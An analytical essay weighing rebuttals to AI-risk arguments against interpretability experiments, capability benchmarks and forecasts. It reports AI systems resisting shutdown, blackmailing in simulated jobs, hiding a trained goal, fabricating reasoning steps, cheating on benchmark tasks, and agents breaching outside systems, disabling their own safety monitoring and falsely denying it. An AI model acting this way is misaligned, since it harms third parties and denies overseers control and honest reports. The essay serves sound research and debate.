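Developers now also train models by rewarding checked results. They let the model write its own answer and score it on whether the answer works, not on how well it predicts human text. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely, even if nobody has ever written anything like them. If the model made a mistake and corrected it in one of those attempts, training reinforces the correction along with the rest of the attempt.

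This weakens the argument that a model can't do better than the people whose text it copied, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not it resembles a human one. It also weakens Shanahan's 2022 view that post-training only slightly skews a model of human language. He was writing mainly about ratings, and said that a post-trained model in effect predicts the words that raters would approve of, but whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

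Sinha and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this can change. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't reliably add up even four numbers from its list in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, which developers made from the same base model largely by rewarding correct answers, managed more than 100. The tested models that reason in writing before answering also didn't copy their earlier mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, because R1 wrote out its reasoning and V3 didn't. But rewards had taught R1 to use that reasoning, so the two effects are hard to separate.

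Training with rewards also matters for the claim about goals. If Anyone Builds It describes a dirty joke that would normally end in a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict the word, but it will often steer the joke to another ending because its training discouraged swearing. P2 is about this kind of steering towards one result rather than another. Avoiding a word is very different from pursuing a plan for months, so the example is a modest one. And as Turner argued, a model trained with rewards won't necessarily pursue reward. But "it only predicts text, so it can't aim at anything" is a poor description of a model that developers have trained to finish tasks.

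If Anyone Builds It argues that even a pure predictor would probably learn to steer, because it would need to direct its own attention to the important parts of a problem. Directing attention within a calculation is very different from trying to change the world, so the argument needs more support than the book provides.

The phrase is still partly true of every model discussed here. They produce their answers one token at a time, and they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote. This helps explain some of their stranger mistakes. According to Millière and Buckner, GPT-3 processed 940 as a single token but split 941 into "9" and "41", which largely explains why language models had trouble with long sums.

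## Experiments on what language models learn and do

Experiments on trained models can test two of the claims behind "it's just next-token prediction." One is that a system trained to predict learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and so will never plan well. The other is that it can't act on goals.

### The Othello experiment

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Telling whether a move is legal therefore requires knowing where the discs of each colour are.

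The researchers told the model none of this. It had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing to indicate which squares were next to each other. It saw only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction broke the rules this often:

- after training on 20 million games of random legal moves: 0.01%
- after training on about 112,000 tournament games: 5.17%
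- before any training: 93.29%

Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. As a further check, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A model trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model. At each layer, a neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, it got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A probe trained the same way on the activations of an untrained Othello model got about 26% wrong, so the probe's own training can't account for the low error rate.

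The model might still have made no use of this information. To find out, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for a single square, then let the model continue. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. On boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in training, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

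This is strong evidence that a network can learn about the process that produced its data by being trained to predict that data. It is weaker evidence about planning, because predicting random moves doesn't require a model to work out how to win.

Even here, the researchers misread part of what they found. A simpler probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, got more than 20% of the squares wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and that the simpler probe works when trained to detect this. The player about to move changes every turn, so no fixed sum will pick out the black discs throughout a game.

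Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that such models may encode less about the board than Li's results suggest. They took networks that predicted legal moves almost perfectly and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but many of the mistaken boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but they did not reliably reproduce the rest of it.

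The two results are closer than they seem. An error rate of 1.7% per square is about one wrong square on a 64-square board. Training to predict moves also helped one of Vafa's networks learn to identify which colour had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a copy trained from scratch.

### Planets and gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the position of every body at regular intervals, and trained a network about the size of GPT-2 to predict the next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems that were not in its training data.

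Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else besides:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to output the strength of the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

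So a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law that generated its data. This is the best evidence here for the surface-patterns claim, and anyone who argues that good prediction requires deep understanding has to account for it.

The network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a chatbot's training data also includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results across five solar systems were poor. But the researchers didn't ask the models to state a law, and all three models are now well over a year old.

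*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the network had failed. One cause was the way Vafa's team had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, it represented positions too imprecisely to calculate distances accurately.

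Liu and colleagues gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. This network predicted well, but when given the previous 100 positions, it used Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the orbit rather than Newton's approach of calculating the force. Its activations contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less exactly (about 0.9).

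The researchers then let the network see only the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network with such a short context can't trace a long curve. Its activations now contained the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999).

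This shows that the original failure wasn't caused by a limit on what such networks can represent. It only partly supports prediction as a way to discover laws, because the researchers chose a window of two positions knowing that Newton's law needs no more. The network with the longer window also made better predictions, so training purely for accuracy would favour the ellipse. Learning the ellipse means learning a real fact about orbits, not just which positions follow which, but that fact isn't enough to predict what happens if a second star enters the system. P1 requires systems that can handle new situations, and low prediction error on familiar ones isn't enough to show that a model can.

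### Tracing computations in Claude

Researchers know what the right answer looks like for Othello and orbits, but not for a commercial language model, where most neurons also serve several unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by building an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" replaced many of the neurons. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered which others on a particular prompt. This gave them a guess about how the real model worked, which they tested by turning the same features up or down in it.

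In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence wouldn't have changed its answer this way, though the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

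The most surprising case was a rhyme. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". You might expect it to improvise until it got near the end and then look for a rhyme. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team expected this too and had set out to show that Claude didn't plan ahead. What they found instead was:

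1. The last word of the first line activated features for sounds that rhyme with "it".
2. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promoted phrases of comparison, which led the model to write "like a".
4. At the end of the line they promoted "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The change worked only when made at the line break. They also inserted the "rabbit" and "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

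Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the copy lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. The copy is also imperfect, so a trace may show steps that the real model doesn't take. Still, the changes they made to the real model had the predicted effects, which are hard to explain if the model never plans past the next word.

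### Do other models plan ahead?

Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they can look for the same thing in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them in *What's the plan?*. They calculated the average difference in a model's activations between first lines that end in one sound and first lines that end in another, then added that difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. One model that had continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing" wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead.

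By itself this doesn't prove much, because the change makes the model treat the first line as if it had ended differently. The rhyme would change even if the model only looked back for it at the last moment. In a better test, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rhyme must have influenced the choice of the words before it. They conclude that hidden planning is universal in such models, even in those with only a billion weights, although it is weaker in the small ones.

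In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. The largest model could complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because features for "accountant" were already active, while the smallest always chose "a". In couplets, though, the models often settled on a rhyme early but did little to lead up to it. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the line it wrote led up to that rhyme no better than its original line had.

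Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of three families. But when they replaced the activations there with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, followed the new rhyme, at most 63% of the time. The others, including one with 70 billion weights, kept relying on the last word of the first line. Those models didn't use the information at the line break, even though it was present. This is why Li and colleagues' changes to the Othello board are stronger evidence than their probe that the model uses its representation of the board.

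These researchers partly disagree about how much preparation counts as "planning". In most of the models they studied, hidden planning of verse covers a few words at best. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training does little to encourage planning because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even where the model would have chosen badly. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the same feature of training for their models' failure to find routes. When a model is trained on the results of its own choices, as agents now are, its early mistakes affect what follows, so it may learn to plan further ahead.

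An agent can write its plan down and follow it, so P1 doesn't require hidden planning. Hidden planning matters more for P4. Hanna and Ameisen point out that earlier researchers had induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their written reasoning, which wouldn't work if a model could scheme without writing anything.

### Models given a goal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues tested whether real models would resist being switched off, as Russell's coffee robot did. A model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions.

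Some leading models resisted shutdown in some situations, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that for twelve of the models, most of the results might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The test therefore contradicts the claim that a language model can never act to stay running, but it doesn't support the claim that models generally do.

The paper also separates three claims that people tend to run together:

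- Some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some future leading systems will too.
- Without substantial intervention, some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The first is an observation, and the second is a reasonable forecast from it, but the third needs much more evidence. In terms of the coffee robot's penalties, if a model dodges a shutdown to finish a quiz, that shows only that its penalty for dodging shutdowns is low, and its penalty for killing people could still be enormous.

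Anthropic tested whether models would harm someone to reach a goal. According to a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it put 16 models from several companies into simulated jobs, gave them goals and placed obstacles in their way. Some resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when the goal required it. At least one model from every company showed some willingness to do this. The same models would normally refuse harmful requests, so a willingness to do anything does not explain their behavior. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, but agents have since misbehaved outside the laboratory.

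In both tests the researchers gave the model its goal in its instructions. In another experiment, which Anthropic describes, researchers used training instead. They trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, and to keep this secret. The model was reluctant to admit the goal when asked directly. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. This shows that a language model can have a lasting goal that no instruction mentions. But the researchers gave it that goal on purpose, while P2 is about goals that nobody intended.

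A smaller example involved no special training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to make up an intermediate step that would lead there, then wrote that step out as if it had calculated it.

Critics can fairly object that the blackmail scenarios are contrived. Each gives an agent a goal, an obstacle and a compromising secret. In a thriller, that setup predictably leads to blackmail, and language models' training data includes many thrillers. On this view, the model is playing the part of a rogue AI and has no goal of its own.

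The usual reply is that a blackmail email does the same damage whether its author is sincere or playing a part. That is true of a real email, but the objection still matters, because a model following the cues of a story may behave well without them. We therefore can't use the share of models that misbehave in a contrived test to estimate how often they will misbehave in real use.

Rare cases can still add up. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day, one task in 10,000 puts the agent in this sort of corner, and the agent then does something harmful half the time:

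1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 50 harmful acts a day

Those figures are invented. The test results are mainly evidence about the 0.5. The objection is about the 0.0001, which someone could estimate only by watching what agents do in ordinary work.

### What researchers still can't explain

Anthropic writes of its models that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Its method for tracing a model's computation captures only a fraction of that computation, even on a short prompt, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent may write thousands of words during a task. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model uses at each step, so it can't explain why the model uses those words and not others.

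Asking a language model how it reached an answer doesn't help much in finding out what it computed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another determines that it must end in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned this explanation separately from its method of adding, presumably from people's descriptions of how they add.

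This should make both sides more careful about what they infer from a model's own words. Hinton made such an inference when he concluded that chatbots want to survive, as did Thorstad when he cited GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours. In both cases, the model's words are evidence of what it will write in that situation, but much weaker evidence of what caused it to write them.

People who build language models know things that most of their critics don't, such as what the training rewards, how the network is arranged and which techniques make it work better. That knowledge doesn't let them explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, or predict whether it will resist shutdown in an untested situation. An engineer who tells a critic "you don't understand how these systems work" may be right, but the engineer can't answer those questions either.

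A system can be both mysterious and harmless, so that ignorance isn't a reason to think the models are dangerous. But it does make P4 harder to dismiss, because inspection is one of the safeguards people hope to rely on. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they searched a model for dangerous reasoning with their present methods and found none, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

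## How the predictions behind the rebuttals turned out

Several replies to the risk argument depended on forecasts. Ng thought dangerous AI was centuries away, LeCun thought language models could never complete long tasks, and Pinker doubted they would improve exponentially. Anyone can check a dated forecast against what happened, regardless of who made it.

### Ng's hundreds of years

In February 2015, when he made the Mars comparison, Ng said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. That forecast would fail if someone built a very capable system with dangerous goals well before about 2115, which nobody has done so far. But Ng seems to have dropped part of it, since by 2023 his guess for something like human-level AI had come down to another 30 or 50 years.

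Most of the other long forecasts are also unresolved. Most of the 300 researchers in Toby Walsh's survey expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years, so their forecast can't be proved right before 2067.

One forecast from the sceptical side has already come true. In Etzioni's poll of March 2016, none of the 80 AAAI Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. The ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" can't be confirmed right until 2041. Another 20 chose "never", a forecast that such a machine would disprove but that no date can confirm.

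### Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement

In February 2023 Pinker said of current AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander quotes this in his open letter, along with Pinker's observation that the models couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander says Pinker also guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep making mistakes like GPT-3's, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, so the 2022 guess soon proved wrong.

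Pinker didn't say what to measure to test his 2023 remark. The usual choice is the time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then has AI agents try the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

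METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes:

320 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 91, or about 6.5 doublings

In METR's fit to all the models it tested from 2023 on, the horizon doubles every 131 days. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, so Pinker was wrong on this measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of METR's human timing data, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

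Pinker has a possible defense. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks get steadily harder. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, about three were below 30 minutes. Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the units, and minutes of human work are not a natural unit of intelligence. But Pinker argued that the mistakes of 2023 were a guide to what would come next, and they turned out to be a poor guide.

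### LeCun's limit on long tasks

In 2024 LeCun said that models that generate one token at a time were "doomed" without a major redesign. He gave no date, but it would count against his prediction if such models completed long, exacting work.

METR's figures are a rough test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons at 50% and 80% success, taken from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

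| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

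LeCun's formula for compounding errors makes a prediction about the last column. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal error, the ratio has to be

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1

All six ratios are higher than the formula predicts. For example, the early Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.1 hours. Under the formula, its success rate should fall to 50% at 9.6 hours, but METR's estimate is 17.4 hours. These figures are very uncertain (the range for the 17.4-hour estimate is 8.5 to 55 hours), and the ratios partly reflect the shape of the curve that METR chose to fit.

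GPT-5's results are more convincing evidence that failures on long tasks aren't just random slips. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, nearly all of the tasks would have mixed results. GPT-5 seems instead to have lacked the ability to do some of them.

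Part of LeCun's complaint is still right. The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% ones. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't tell from these figures how long a task to give it.

LeCun has since narrowed his claim. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI only replays the knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions to his general claim that the models were doomed. He could answer that training on checked results was the major redesign he asked for, but the models still produce one token at a time, the feature he blamed.

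### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a severe test of the error argument, because one false step ruins a proof. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language and a small program checks each one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This result is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof the following month, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

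The model may have made errors on the way to the proof. A system can try a step, have it rejected and try another, and LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of correction. The proof also contradicts the older idea that a language model can only repeat what people have written, since nobody had written this proof before.

### How far the evidence supports P1

A program can check answers in software and mathematics, which makes it easy to train models on them. It is much less clear how well the same systems do elsewhere.

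Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's update of November 2026. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best recent models had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and found it a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

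Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures OpenAI published on its own research. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

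Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with an extrapolation of METR's trend to September 2026, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. According to Naam, that is 133 times what OpenAI found for its own work and 177 times what Google found, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence by extending METR's trend has to explain that difference.

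The 80% horizon is a harsh measure for real work, though. Critics of the comparison have pointed out to Naam that some tasks employees hand out are impossible. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect worker succeeds at most 80% of the time, and any real worker's 80% horizon is close to zero.

This evidence makes P1 more likely than it looked in 2015 or 2023, but doesn't establish it. Carlsmith's version requires systems that outperform the best people at research, strategy and persuasion, and current systems do so only in parts of research. The evidence also leaves P2, P3 and P4 open, because a system's ability to prove a theorem in physics is not evidence about whether it would let people switch it off.

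METR's attempt to measure a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bears on P2 because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Like the agent with the bucket on its head, it pursued the score instead of doing what the designers wanted. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

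### Agents that got out of bounds

Agents have also misbehaved in ways that affected outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Later in October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

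The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident during a test that July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* says that no harm resulted.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents he knew of at the start of October. In *'I think he's completely deluded'*, Constantin (2026) reports that he said "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and called their sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running software without affecting anything outside it. LeCun blames the engineers rather than the agents, so he sees better engineering as the remedy. An OpenAI safety researcher partly agrees, telling Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, that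 there was a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

LeCun's reading of the agents' behaviour is compatible with P2, however, because a system can do exactly what you asked and still not do what you meant. Hinton describes the agents in nearly the same way but disagrees with LeCun about where their behaviour leads. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He adds that such a system might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, which is a strong form of P3.

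The leaky sandboxes count towards P4, though LeCun can fairly reply that these were the small early failures he said people would learn from. If the companies fix the sandboxes and the incidents stop, he will have been right about that.

Several kinds of evidence could help to decide whether the fault was in the sandboxes or in the agents:

- Put different models in the same sandbox. If only the sandbox matters, they should misbehave about equally often.
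- Repair the sandbox and read the logs. An agent that was only wandering through an open door will stop when it is shut, but one that keeps trying the lock has a different problem.
- State the limit plainly in the instructions, and see whether the agent still crosses it.
- Look for concealment. An agent that believes it did what it was told has no obvious reason to deny it.

The UK institute has done some of this. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, so the choice of model matters as well as the sandbox. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think nobody is watching. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A misunderstanding about who might get hurt doesn't easily explain this.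 The model may have thought the task required the attack, so a weaker form of LeCun's reading is still possible. The false denial at OpenAI fits that reading less well, though LeCun gave his interview before OpenAI described the case.

### The risk advocates' forecasts

People who worry about AI have also made bad forecasts, in both directions. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, as commenters noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best score was about 75%. One of the scenario's curves also had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The longest in METR's data for that year is GPT-5.2's 66 minutes, and even the early Mythos Preview, four months later, reached only 3.1 hours.

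ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, admitted something similar. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was then a little over two.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, erred in the other direction and underestimated progress. In January 2026, her best guess was that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March she thought this much too conservative, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. Her guess will be hard to score, since METR says its older set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

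"AI 2027" has done better on how much AI would speed up AI research. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because AI was doing the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. METR's estimate is rough (1.3 to 3 times), and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found informative.

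Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, builds an alarming calculation on it. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. To double the total without extra computing power, she reckons, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

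speed of discovery = √(work × experiments)

With the same experiments, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find. If speedups of that size compound, an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. It will have failed if superintelligence doesn't exist by November 2027.

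None of the dated forecasts of disaster has been tested yet. The earliest, in "AI 2027" and in Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed, run to about 2030, and Hubinger's and Hinton's run well beyond that. Yudkowsky's forecast has no date. It applies only if someone builds superhuman AI in much the way people were trying to in 2023, so it can't fail until someone does and people survive. He didn't add the condition to avoid being tested, but he can't claim any successes for the forecast either. Shane Legg's forecast is easier to judge. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, and on the evidence from ordinary work this now looks somewhat early.

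No AI catastrophe has occurred, so anyone who predicted one by now was wrong, but this is little evidence against the risk argument. Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of the risk was a little over 10% by 2070. Spread evenly over 48 years, that is about 0.2% a year, or 1% by the end of 2026. Someone who accepted his estimate would therefore have been 99% sure of seeing no catastrophe so far. The argument also gives no reason to expect a catastrophe before systems of the kind P1 describes exist.

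### What a forecasting record is worth

A record of this sort is some evidence about a person's judgement. Suppose good forecasters get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and poor ones get 50%, and you have no idea which kind someone is. After three misses in a row, the chance that you are dealing with a good one is

0.2³ ÷ (0.2³ + 0.5³) = 0.008 ÷ 0.133 ≈ 6%

These numbers are invented, but the effect is real, and it is a reason to trust Pinker less the next time he says what AI won't do. Some caution is warranted, because Alexander picked Pinker's forecasts to embarrass him, and a list chosen by an opponent will leave out the good ones. Greenblatt and Cotra published their own misses, so readers can learn more from those about how the two of them work.

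Being right about one question may also be weak evidence of being right about another. The AAAI Fellows knew enough about AI in 2016 to be right about the next ten years, but P4 is partly about how companies behave when they compete for customers, and the Fellows' answers don't show that they knew anything about that.

A forecaster's record matters most when a forecast comes without reasons, because readers then have only the forecaster's judgement to rely on. Pinker was wrong about exponential improvement in 2023, but he gave a reason for his complaint that probabilities of doom are "moods with decimal points", and his error doesn't weaken that reason.
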